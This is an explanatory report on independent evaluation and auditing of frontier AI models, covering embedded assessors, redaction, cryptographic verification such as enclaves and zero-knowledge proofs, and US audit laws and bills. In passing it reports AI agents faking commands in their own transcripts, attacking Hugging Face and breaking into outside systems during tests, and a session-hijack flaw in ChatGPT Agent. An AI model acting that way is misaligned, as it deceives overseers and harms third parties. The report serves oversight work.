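In mid-November OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had agreements with four embedded assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire (which specialises in studying the inner workings of models). Each has an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask assessors to delay publication.

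| Engagement (all 2026) | What the outsiders could use | What the developer could do to the report |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of Claude Mythos 5.1, September | Company answers, 212 benchmark scores, ten business days with the model | Review and edit it; METR approved the final text |
| Review of Anthropic's misalignment section, October | The internal version of the risk report | Veto or redact it |
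| OpenAI and Hugging Face investigation, August | About 1,300 transcripts, the message board and staff answers | Redact non-public information, but not the high-level scope and terms |
| Anthropic acceleration assessment, November | Internal data and about 15 interviews | Redact non-public information; METR could say so |
| METR's embedded team at Anthropic, from October | Employee-like access for six people | Require narrow redactions; no veto |
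| OpenAI's four embedded assessors, from November | Whatever falls within each agreed scope | Redact confidential information; request a delay |

The new terms are a clear improvement, mainly because a company that dislikes a finding can no longer suppress the whole report. It is harder to judge how narrow Anthropic's redactions will be in practice. Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from the acceleration assessment only three weeks after announcing the terms, but that project had begun in August and may not be a fair example.

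Redaction is not always so heavy. Earlier in the year, METR ran a pilot study of the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that none of the four companies removed anything important to its conclusions beyond what the report noted. The subject probably explains the difference, since evidence about how to do AI research faster is much more useful to a competitor than evidence about whether an agent might misbehave.

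Delaying a finding can matter as much as redacting it. At the pace models are improving, a warning published one model generation late is of little use to people already using the model. A company may need a few weeks to fix a security hole before anyone describes it publicly, which is standard practice in computer security, but that isn't a reason to delay a finding that a test was too easy.

Control over an evaluation's scope is harder for outsiders to notice than redaction. A redaction can leave a visible mark, and METR has secured the right to describe the redacted material, but readers won't notice the absence of a question that the evaluator was never allowed to ask. METR listed the excluded questions in its Hugging Face report, and every evaluator could do the same in a paragraph. Having four assessors makes it more likely that someone will publicly disagree with OpenAI. But if each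 has a separate scope, there could also be a problem that none of them is assigned to examine.

Companies have some reason to be cautious about whom they let in. METR reported two security incidents this year. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in the other they systematically probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. A similar theft from a team with employee-like access could do more damage, which is a good reason to make evaluators work on company equipment.

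Deep access also doesn't make a result repeatable. EconoTimes reports that when Anthropic announced its terms, Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, wanted expertise and repeatable tests alongside access. The British institute can run its cyber range on the next model and compare the results. But nobody outside Anthropic and METR can redo the acceleration assessment, so for now its credibility depends largely on METR's reputation.

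### Testing agreements with the US government

The American government also tests models by agreement with the companies. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first such agreements in August 2024 with the US AI Safety Institute, now called CAISI. NIST said the institute would get access to major new models from each company before and after public release. The agreements also covered joint research on how to evaluate models and reduce their risks.

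Outside evaluators have prompted at least one useful correction. In September 2025, OpenAI reported that the centre had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with another technique could take over the agent's session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. It is sensible to fix a security flaw before disclosing it, but the public learned of these flaws from OpenAI, which could decide how much to tell.

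These agreements are voluntary and don't give the centre a regulator's powers. It can advise a company against releasing a model, but it can't stop the release. In the more recent White House Accord on Super Intelligence, companies including Anthropic also voluntarily pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators.

The centre has more freedom when it evaluates models whose weights are public. In September 2025 it published a critical evaluation of several DeepSeek models. It needed nothing from the company, so it could choose its own questions and publish what it found. But it had no more access than any other outsider to DeepSeek's internal tests, training records or unreleased models.

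## Can a claim be checked without exposing the model or the test?

When METR assessed the pace of Anthropic's research, it had to see the company's secrets, and everyone else had to trust METR. For some claims, cryptography can avoid both problems. It lets an outsider confirm that a particular program ran a particular test on a particular model, without the outsider seeing the model's weights or the developer seeing the test.

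Evaluators also need to keep their tests secret. To test a closed model, they normally send their exercises to the developer's computers and rely on the developer's promise not to keep them. Kang (2026), in *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference*, points out that companies offering "zero data retention" state a policy but give no evidence that their software follows it. After an investigation in November found privacy failures at several companies that run models for customers, the marketplace OpenRouter removed 125 services from its zero-retention list. Tests can also leak by accident. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, cite research that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in the training of about half of the 31 models examined.

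### A fingerprint published in advance

The simplest tool is a hash, a short fingerprint of a file. A common method, SHA-256, turns any file, from a one-line note to the weights of a large model, into a string of 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, and changing one number in the weights gives a completely different one. Nobody has published a practical way to work back from the string to the file, or to make two files with the same string.

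A developer can therefore publish a hash today and the file later. Anyone can then hash the file and check that the result matches the published hash, which shows that the developer hasn't changed the file. Cryptographers call the published hash a commitment. Suppose the invented developer wants to prove that it set its threshold at 20 exercises before it saw the score, but doesn't want to announce the threshold yet. If it hashed only the number 20, a reader could hash every number from 0 to 40 to find the match. So it adds a long random number to the file before hashing it, and reveals both numbers later.

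The developer could still cheat by committing to 10 in one place and 20 in another, then revealing only the 20 once it knew the model had scored 12. Commitments therefore need to go in a single dated register. Hashes also change when a company compresses its weights to save money, even if the model behaves almost identically. But the company can switch off a filter without changing the hash, unless the hashed file includes the filter. Outsiders can't hash secret weights themselves, so they need some other reason to believe the published hash belongs to the model in use.

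### Tamper-evident logs and random samples

Hashes can also protect test logs. If each entry includes the hash of the entry before it, a change to Tuesday's entry alters every later hash. A developer that sends the newest hash to an outsider each evening can't rewrite Tuesday's entry on Friday without creating a mismatch. But the developer could have written a false entry on Tuesday, or run a test without logging it. A tamper-evident log would have preserved the faked commands that OpenAI's agents put in their own transcripts. *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, a review of the field by the technology firm noze, adds that an ordinary log shows that somebody used a model but not which weights produced the answer.

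Auditors rarely have time to read every log, so they take a random sample. If the developer altered 2% of a very large set, each log drawn has a 98% chance of being genuine, and the chance that all the logs in a sample of 150 are genuine is 0.98^150, or about 5%. The auditor therefore has about a 95% chance of drawing at least one altered log. The size of the set hardly matters, as long as it is much larger than the sample.

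The calculation assumes that the auditor can recognise an altered log. If the auditor recognises only half of the altered logs, the chance of catching the developer falls to about 78%. The auditor can improve those odds through recomputation, which means rerunning the recorded work on the same weights and comparing the output. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), the research group FAR.AI's account of a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, lists recomputation among the main ways to produce evidence without giving outsiders free access to a company's weights.

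Sampling is poor at finding rare changes and works badly on small sets. If the developer altered a single log out of 10,000, a sample of 150 would include it only 1.5% of the time. Suppose instead that the invented developer's model solved 16 exercises, and staff altered four of the 40 logs to bring the score down to 12. An auditor who read ten logs at random would miss all four altered ones about 30% of the time, so it would be better to read all 40.

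The developer must also commit to the full set of logs before the auditor chooses the sample, because otherwise it could alter the chosen logs. If the developer deleted four complete test runs before committing, the auditor could not detect this by sampling the remaining logs and would need a separate record, such as the company's computing bills.

### Secure hardware

A secure enclave is a sealed-off part of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner can't read. Trask and colleagues explain how it works. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to create a private key for signing messages. The manufacturer also publishes certificates, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. The chip encrypts the enclave's memory with a temporary key, which it destroys when the enclave stops running, so a data-centre employee who pulled out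 the memory would get only scrambled data.

The chip also hashes each layer of software as it loads, then signs the results in a report called an attestation. Before sending any secrets, a user compares the hashes in the report with those of the program they expect. They also send a fresh random number that the report must contain, so nobody can pass off an old report as a new one. The program's developers need to publish source code that produces exactly the same file no matter who builds it. Then one honest person who rebuilds the program and gets a different hash can expose a substitution.

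An attestation shows which program is running, but the program could still contain an instruction to send the test to the developer. Both sides therefore have to approve the code, which is awkward when some of it is secret. In Trask and colleagues' solution, each side shows most of its code and hides the sensitive parts. Software then checks that the hidden parts use only approved functions, such as basic mathematical operations, that can't send data out of the enclave.

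### One test from start to finish

Suppose an outside evaluator has written 40 new hacking exercises and wants to run them on a developer's model. The developer won't share the model's weights, and the evaluator won't reveal the exercises.

1. The developer publishes a hash of the weights it plans to release. The evaluator publishes a hash of the exercises, the marking rules and the test settings, with a random number added.
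2. One of them rents a machine with a secure enclave and starts a program that both have approved. Each asks the chip for an attestation and checks it.
3. Each sends its secret files through an encrypted connection that only the approved program can read. The program hashes the files and stops if either hash differs from the published one.
4. The program runs the exercises, marks them and produces a signed statement with both hashes and the score, 12 out of 40. It then erases everything and shuts down.
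5. After release, an outsider compares the hash in the statement with the hash of the deployed model. If the developer also serves customers from secure hardware, the chips there can sign the hash of the weights they load. If not, the outsider has to use another method, such as a zero-knowledge proof.

The fifth step depends on equipment that companies are only starting to use for their customers. The cryptography writer Andrew Miller notes in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (2026) that OpenAI said in November it was testing a private service of this kind. He adds that public logs of attestations would let an auditor check later which code ran on a given day. Anthropic and the security firm Pattern Labs have published research on a similar system, intended partly to protect Anthropic's model weights from theft.

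The signed statement would establish which test ran on which model, but not whether the test was the right one. The signature would be just as valid if the exercises were too easy or weak elicitation had kept the score down. The statement also can't rule out the existence of other models. A developer could submit a modest model for testing while its staff used a much stronger one that it had never committed to.

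A developer could also submit several versions and publish only the best result. Trask and colleagues cite a laboratory that tested 27 private variants on a public leaderboard and published the top scorer. An enclave would make this harder to hide from the evaluator, who must approve each run, but the public would learn of it only if the evaluator were free to disclose the number of runs.

Secrecy can also make the test worse. In Trask and colleagues' design, the evaluator receives aggregate scores, and can't tell from a score of 12 alone that a faulty tool stopped the model at the first step. The two sides would have to agree beforehand to let the evaluator see the transcripts, and the developer might then worry about what else the transcripts revealed.

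### From GPT-2 to Gemini

*Attestable Audits* (2025) proposed running safety benchmarks in secure hardware so that users could check that a model complied with the rules, but it acknowledges that this leaves users dependent on the hardware's suppliers. Two pilots with OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, show how far the idea has got in practice.

The first took place in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that they used GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, and five rows of a biology dataset as stand-ins for real secrets. Each organisation saw a fake version of the other's files, so that researchers could write the test code without the originals. The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results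 took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and people spent nearly all the rest agreeing on what to run.

*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, August 2026) describes the second pilot, which protected real secrets. Outsiders tested a Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, without seeing its weights or showing Google their prompts. The model ran in Google's cloud on an NVIDIA H100, a chip widely used for AI. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested it with unpublished prompts from MLCommons, an industry consortium that maintains benchmarks. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own private prompts, which tried to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore.

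Trask and colleagues, citing a 2023 publication, put the enclave's computing overhead at less than 5%. If the invented developer's exercises needed 1,000 hours of chip time, the enclave would add fewer than 50, so the extra computing is a weak excuse for refusing this kind of test.

The pilot is an advance, but Google's description of the model as "frontier class" is generous, because Flash Lite is one of the company's smaller models and dates from 2025. A larger model has to run on many chips at once, and the 2024 pilot's report warned that the timing of messages between chips could leak information about the model. Both groups in the 2026 pilot also used written prompts, but an agent doing a hacking exercise needs tools and a practice network, which would have to fit inside the sealed environment or connect to it without creating a leak.

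More evidence should come from the US government, since NIST has agreed to run evaluations with PySyft, the OpenMined software behind both pilots.

### Faulty chips and the companies that make them

Enclaves have a long record of security flaws. Researchers have inferred secrets from side effects of a chip's work, such as timing, or deliberately caused errors in it. *Attestable Audits* cites BadRAM, an attack that gives the processor false information about its memory so that two addresses lead to the same place. Manufacturers can fix some flaws with new firmware. An attestation includes the firmware version, so a user can refuse to send secrets to an outdated machine, but this doesn't protect against flaws nobody has reported.

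Users also have to trust the chip maker. The lowest layers of software on the chip are secret, so outsiders can't rebuild them and compare hashes. If the chip maker's certification keys leaked, whoever obtained them could forge attestations. Trask and colleagues argue that the cloud company and the chip maker would have to collude to defeat the system, so a user who thinks collusion is unlikely can have high confidence in it. Rival governments would find it harder to believe that collusion is unlikely, especially if one of them could pressure the chip maker.

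In the Gemini pilot, Google owned both the model and the cloud, so the evaluators relied on other companies' chips to keep Google from reading data on its own machines. According to noze, NVIDIA's documentation for the H100 excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from its protection, and a cloud company has physical access to every chip in its buildings. Nobody has suggested that Google attempted such an attack. A later test could avoid this risk by using a cloud that neither side owns.

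Secure hardware also protects data only while the data is inside it. Miller reports that OpenRouter disconnected three providers after an investigator planted fake secrets in prompts and found that someone had used them. One of the three was apparently Phala, which runs only enclave-based services. The secrets may have leaked before they reached an enclave, because a prompt can pass through other companies' software on the way there. An evaluator therefore has to check every system the data passes through.

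### Zero-knowledge proofs

A developer can use a zero-knowledge proof to prove that the weights it committed to produced a particular answer. The proof reveals nothing about the weights and does not require trust in the chip maker.

In simplified form, the developer writes out the steps of the calculation in an enormous table, then encodes the table so that one false step spoils a large share of the entries. It commits to the table with hashes and reveals entries at random positions, and the verifier checks that they are consistent. If a false step spoiled half the entries, 50 random checks would all miss it about once in a quadrillion attempts. The positions are calculated from the commitment itself, so the developer can't pick convenient ones. Random numbers mixed into the table prevent the revealed entries from exposing the weights.

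Until recently this was far too slow for large models. In March, *NanoZK* (2026) reported measurements only for very small pieces of a model and projected performance at the scale of GPT-2. In August a start-up called Attestable announced that it could prove the output of Gemma 4 31B, a model with 31 billion parameters, at 53 tokens (words or parts of words) a second on one H100. But noze found that the company had not named its proof system or released anything that would let others repeat the measurement.

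The best public result so far is FlashProve, which Anthropic released as free software on 2 November with researchers from EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents it partly as a tool for checking whether companies comply with limits on the pace of AI development. The team tested it on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters, though it uses only about 17 billion of them for each token. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives the main figures:

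| Step | Cost |
|---|---|
| Committing to the weights | About 39 minutes, once per model |
| Producing proofs | About 110 tokens a second on one H100 |
| Storing the proof of a 1,024-token request | 18.78 MB |
| Checking that proof | About 17 seconds on an ordinary processor |

At that speed, FlashProve processes 1,000 tokens in about nine seconds. The only earlier proof for the same model took 14.3 hours, according to *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026).

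Proving an answer still takes 72 to 94 times as much chip time as producing it, according to Pogorelec. At that rate, proving the invented developer's 1,000-hour test would take 72,000 to 94,000 hours. An enclave would add at most 50 hours. FlashProve can't prove a test like this yet. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, notes that it is limited to 1,024 tokens per request, and an agent that works on a hacking exercise for hours produces far more text than that.

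The software could also have mistakes. Claude helped build it, and the team wrote its main security guarantees in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. But Anthropic doesn't promise that the paper, the Lean version and the working code describe exactly the same system, so someone has to compare them by hand.

FlashProve also doesn't hide the test from the developer, who has to run the model on each exercise to produce the proof. An evaluator with secret tasks therefore still needs an enclave. Zero-knowledge proofs are more useful for the last step of the worked example, checking that customers get the model the evaluator tested.

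The developer wouldn't have to prove every answer for that. FlashProve can produce proofs after answers have been sent, so an auditor could choose 150 short answers at random from those customers had already received. If the developer had used a different model for 2% of them, the auditor would again have about a 95% chance of catching it. This time the auditor could recognise every substituted answer, because the developer couldn't produce a valid proof for it. At FlashProve's reported speed, proving 150 full-length requests would take one H100 about 23 minutes. However, the developer would have to keep customers' requests until the auditor had chosen which to check, and it can't do that for customers it has promised zero data retention.

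## Which laws, bills and agreements call for outside audits?

A developer can refuse nearly every kind of checking described so far unless someone requires it to cooperate. In Europe, companies that sign the code of practice must have outsiders test their models, with some generous exceptions. Illinois is the only American state that requires outside audits of frontier developers, and the first audits will not begin until 2028. Six companies have promised the White House that each will hire an auditor by the end of 2026. Bills in Congress and California would impose stronger duties, but they have not yet passed.

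### A clean audit in Illinois

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. It requires every large frontier developer to hire an independent third party each year to audit its compliance. The duty starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a company first becomes a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the law firm Skadden. The auditor's report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the Act, explain each deviation and recommend improvements.

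The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls, which are the ways a company makes sure its staff follow its policies. The Act doesn't define the term, but DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), a guide from another law firm, notes that the assessment must cover whether the company has assigned senior people to carry out its safety framework and given them the power to do so.

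The two firms disagree about how much of the law the audit covers. Levi and colleagues describe an audit of compliance with the Act's obligations in general, while DLA Piper says it covers only the section on safety frameworks. Under the broader reading, an auditor would probably also check whether the company reported incidents within 72 hours and whether it retaliated against whistleblowers.

On either reading, the auditor does not certify that a model is safe. Suppose the invented developer promises in its framework to run 40 hacking exercises before each release and sets the threshold at 20 solved. The auditor could confirm that staff ran all 40 on the right model, that the model solved 12, and that the executive in charge could have delayed the launch. The developer would then get a clean report. It would also get one if it had set the threshold at 35, or allowed the model only one attempt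 at each exercise, as long as its framework permitted this.

An auditor who thinks the threshold is reckless may have no obvious place to say so, because the recommendations the Act calls for are about how the developer can improve its "policies and processes for ensuring compliance", in the wording DLA Piper quotes.

A compliance audit is still useful because it checks whether the testing happened as described. An auditor with the logs could notice four missing test runs, and the Act requires the developer to give its auditor access to all necessary materials.

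Within 30 days of getting the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the report to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. The developer makes the redactions itself, under much the same rules as in California. DLA Piper points out that the state gets the redacted version too, and that the Act gives no official an explicit right to see the full one. The Attorney General could probably get the full report in a lawsuit, since the developer must keep it while it deploys the model and for five years afterward. Anthropic's cuts to METR's assessment make heavy redaction a realistic worry here too.

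If a company skips the audit, Illinois can fine it as much as $1 million the first time and $3 million each time after that. Brundage and colleagues' estimate suggests that the first fine might be no more than the cost of an AAL-2 audit, so embarrassment is likely to be a stronger incentive than the fine.

The audit could also give companies more reason to write vague frameworks, since the Attorney General could use each deviation the auditor lists as evidence. Companies have until January 2028 to loosen their frameworks, because the duties to publish a framework and to hire an auditor start on the same day. For the same reason, no auditor can report on a full year of compliance before 2029.

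### California regulates auditors first

California nearly required audits before Illinois did. SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required third-party audits. In July 2025 the state Assembly's Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee proposed adding them to the bill's successor, SB 53. Auditors would have checked each year whether a developer had complied with its own safety protocol, as an expert group convened by Newsom had recommended. The requirement would not have started until 2030, to give a "nascent industry" of AI auditors time to grow.

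The clause was gone by the time Newsom signed the bill in September. Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that technology industry lobbying had weakened the bill. The shortage of auditors was a reasonable argument for delaying the audit requirement but a weak one for dropping it, because few people will build auditing firms if nobody has to hire them.

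The July draft also contained a cheaper but useful measure that would have required developers to disclose how long outside evaluators had with a model before release, whether they were independent, and what limits the company had put on their work or on what they could tell the public. The final law requires developers to disclose only the extent of the evaluators' involvement. Under the draft, Anthropic might have had to disclose the veto it held over METR's October review, if that review had been part of a model's pre-release assessment.

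On 9 September 2026 Newsom signed two laws about AI auditors. SB 813 sets criteria for designating independent verification organisations, which are private bodies that assess AI systems. AB 1405 requires California's Government Operations Agency to set up a registry of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may carry out a "covered AI audit", which is an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law (Xinhua, *California enacts new AI auditing laws*, 2026). AB 1405 also sets standards for auditors' independence, transparency and integrity (Fox-Sowell, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026).

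These laws set rules for who may audit, but they don't require frontier developers to hire an auditor. California's registry may open a year after auditors start work in Illinois. Xinhua reports that the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both bills because they would create a Californian auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing. OpenAI supported both bills and urged Congress to adopt mandatory requirements. Virginia has only told its officials to study whether a system of independent verifiers is feasible.

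On 7 December, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced the AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act (AB 1), or ASSURE Act. The bill would require large frontier developers to host state-assigned evaluators. These are companies that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development (Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act*, 2026). Developers would have to assess models for catastrophic risk before using them internally and before releasing them. They would have 24 hours to report a critical safety incident, or one hour if lives were at imminent risk.

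The bill would also let the California Office of Emergency Services order a company to suspend a model's training, use or release, as Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports. The agency can't do this now. Bauer-Kahan's office argues that it isn't clear whether SB 53 required OpenAI to report its agents' attack on Hugging Face, so the public has had to rely on companies to voluntarily disclose what happened.

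Mowshowitz (2026), who has read the bill and strongly supports it, summarises it in *RTFB* as SB 53 with embedded evaluators and "actual enforcement". The bill would lower the computing threshold to 10^25 operations, the same as Europe's. A companion bill, SB 27, would make developers publish monthly figures on how they divide their computing between research, serving customers and reducing risk. Someone independent would have to verify the figures, which would require the compute accounting described earlier.

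State Attorney General Rob Bonta sponsors both bills, and the Speaker of the Assembly is a co-author of AB 1, so they have better prospects than most. But legislators have not yet voted on either. Newsom leaves office in January, so his successor will decide whether to sign or veto them.

### The White House accord

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow AI development, and companies disclosed more cases of AI agents breaking into outside systems during tests. President Trump dismissed warnings about AI safety as a "hoax" early that month. On 29 September he signed an accord on frontier model safety with the heads of leading companies (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

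Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the accord as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The six companies that signed it were SpaceX (which owns xAI), Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. Trump issued an executive order alongside it. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

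The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies agreed some with the government's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them from a White House statement:

| Deadline | What each company has said it will do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own safety-monitoring team, appoint an outside auditor, and publish a dated plan for technical safety controls |
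| End of January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for those controls, and aim to convene an independent committee of its board to check compliance |

These companies will therefore have auditors a year before Illinois requires any. But a company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The schedule doesn't include a public report either. Anthropic and OpenAI, which already have evaluators on their premises, may have to do very little.

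The companies' standards for technical controls may be hard to audit at first. IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), a Chinese report that draws on the American outlet Semafor, says nobody has yet fully defined the "key areas" that the controls are meant to monitor. An auditor starting in January may find that each company has written its own definition. The last item on the list is the weakest because companies only have to aim to hold a meeting, so they can comply without holding one.

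Companies also face no penalty for missing a date (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). The White House has some influence, because it can embarrass a company publicly or press for something stricter. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reported in September that the White House was considering whether to turn the accord into binding regulation.

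### Does a new model need federal approval?

Formally, a company doesn't need the federal government's permission to release a frontier model. In June Trump signed an executive order to have federal agencies review new models, but Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes these reviews as voluntary. Companies' testing agreements with CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI centre, are also voluntary.

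Voluntary review may be stricter in practice. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says that a Senate bill requiring approval before release would "in effect" formalise the Trump administration's current approach. This is compatible with review being voluntary, because a company that sells to the government and depends on its goodwill may treat a reviewer's objection as a refusal.

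If so, the arrangement has the drawbacks of a licensing system without its safeguards. A company can't appeal a refusal that was never officially made. The public can't tell what standard the reviewers applied, or whether they found a problem and allowed the model's release anyway.

### Five federal proposals

Members of Congress have written several bills that would write outside scrutiny into law. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, on 4 June. They turned part of it into the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July, and Trahan has since revised that bill. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act in early December. The same week, Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, which they had outlined on 19 November.

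The table's entries for the three latest texts are based on Hashim and colleagues. Its entry for the FRONTIER Act as introduced is based on the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Dashes mark details that the comparison leaves out.

| Proposal | Who checks | How often, and with what access | Power to block a model | Effect on state law | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
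| Great American AI Act (draft, June) | Private verifiers with a federal licence | — | — | Overrides state laws on developing models for three years | — |
| FRONTIER Act (as introduced, July) | An independent auditor; the largest companies also need a licensed verifier | Yearly audit; verifiers work continuously and can see unredacted records at any time | Commerce Secretary can suspend development, internal use or release in an emergency | Bars state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports for frontier developers | Main rules due within 180 days |
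| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Private verifiers | — | Government can block dangerous models | Leaves stronger state laws alone | — |
| MONITOR Act | Private verifiers | Evaluation before release | No release without approval | Leaves stronger state laws alone | — |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside companies | Tests before internal use and before release | Commerce Secretary can block release | Leaves stronger state laws alone | Emergency powers almost at once; most duties after 18 months |

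The original FRONTIER Act distinguishes most clearly between checking compliance and judging safety. A company with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development over three years would need a yearly compliance audit, similar to Illinois's. One with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending would also need a verifier to judge whether its safeguards were good enough. If the invented developer were that large, its verifier would have to judge whether 20 exercises was the right threshold, which the Illinois auditor doesn't have to consider.

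The bill defines "good enough" as mitigation that makes a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This principle is sensible but very hard to apply, because current evaluations don't measure the probability of a disaster. If a model is worth $10 billion a year and might cause a $100 billion disaster, it passes when the annual chance of disaster is 1% (an expected loss of $1 billion) and fails when the chance is 20% (an expected loss of $20 billion). Two honest verifiers could estimate different probabilities from the same test results and reach opposite conclusions.

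A verifier who believed a catastrophe was imminent would have 72 hours to refer the model to the Commerce Secretary. The Secretary could issue a provisional order lasting 45 days, or make a written finding and issue a final order lasting 90 days, renewable only on a fresh finding. The government would have to justify the order at a hearing. Defying it could cost a company $10 million per violation per day. An ordinary breach, such as skipping the yearly audit, could cost $1 million a day, whereas Illinois caps the penalty for a first violation at $1 million in total.

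The same section would make these orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would protect companies from informal pressure but also take away whatever unofficial power the administration has now.

### Who should do the testing?

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three current bills. Under that bill, government evaluators would test models against government standards, whereas FRONTIER and MONITOR leave assessment to private organisations. Schiff wrote in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) that "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies were one of the most promising ideas he had heard, and that the law should require them.

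The main argument for private verifiers is that they can adapt faster than government agencies, which often hire slowly and pay less than AI companies. Several verifiers might also find weaknesses that a single agency would miss. Andrew Freedman runs Fathom, a group that promotes private verification. He wants a competitive market of verifiers who are "accountable for real-world outcomes", according to a statement published by Capitol Releases.

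But such a market would have very few customers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on a proposal for private assessors, counts roughly five frontier laboratories and suggests that government testing could be both faster and more independent. Government staff can also use secret information about weapons and cyberattacks that private firms may not be allowed to see. The UK AI Security Institute's tests of OpenAI's models show that a public body can do this work.

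The Institute for Security and Technology adds that a rule requiring federal tests before release is only as strong as the agency's capacity to run them. Suppose five developers each release six models a year and a team needs four weeks per model, about the minimum that Europe's code considers appropriate. One team could test 13 models a year, so the agency would need three teams to test all 30. With only one, it would have to delay most releases or allow them untested. Tests before internal use would add to the workload.

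The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know. Neither government staff nor private auditors have solved this problem, which is equally hard for both. Dividing the work between them seems more practical than choosing one. Private auditors could check logs, controls and promises, which is close to what auditors do elsewhere, while government staff could run the most sensitive tests of weapons and hacking ability.

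### State law in the way

The Great American AI Act ran into trouble mainly because of preemption, the power of federal law to override state law. The American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* explains that the draft would block, for three years, state laws on training, evaluation standards and conditions for releasing frontier models. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) argues that it could override the frontier laws that states had already passed. If Congress had adopted it that summer, California could not have enforced much of SB 53 until 2029.

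Supporters wanted one national rule instead of 50. Critics quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* called the draft "a giveaway to the AI industry". Bullock (2026), of the Institute for Law & AI, offers a more useful criticism in *Congress Should Do Something*, which called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety but argued that its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good as written. A three-year ban on state rules would be a lot to accept in exchange for federal duties that agencies might take much of that time to put into effect.

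The first FRONTIER Act narrowed the ban to the subjects the bill itself regulated. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect children and set rules for their own purchases. Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* presents this as answering the earlier criticism, and describes the bill as taking precedence over new state laws. But Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets of the clause, so the Illinois audit might not have survived. The bill would also have created a federal audit, though, with far larger penalties.

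By December, none of the three current bills overrode stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues call this a "remarkable shift" in what is politically acceptable. The shift may have reduced Republican support, since Obernolte has not formally joined the revised FRONTIER Act. Of the three, only the SAFE AI Act has sponsors from both parties.

### How long Congress might take

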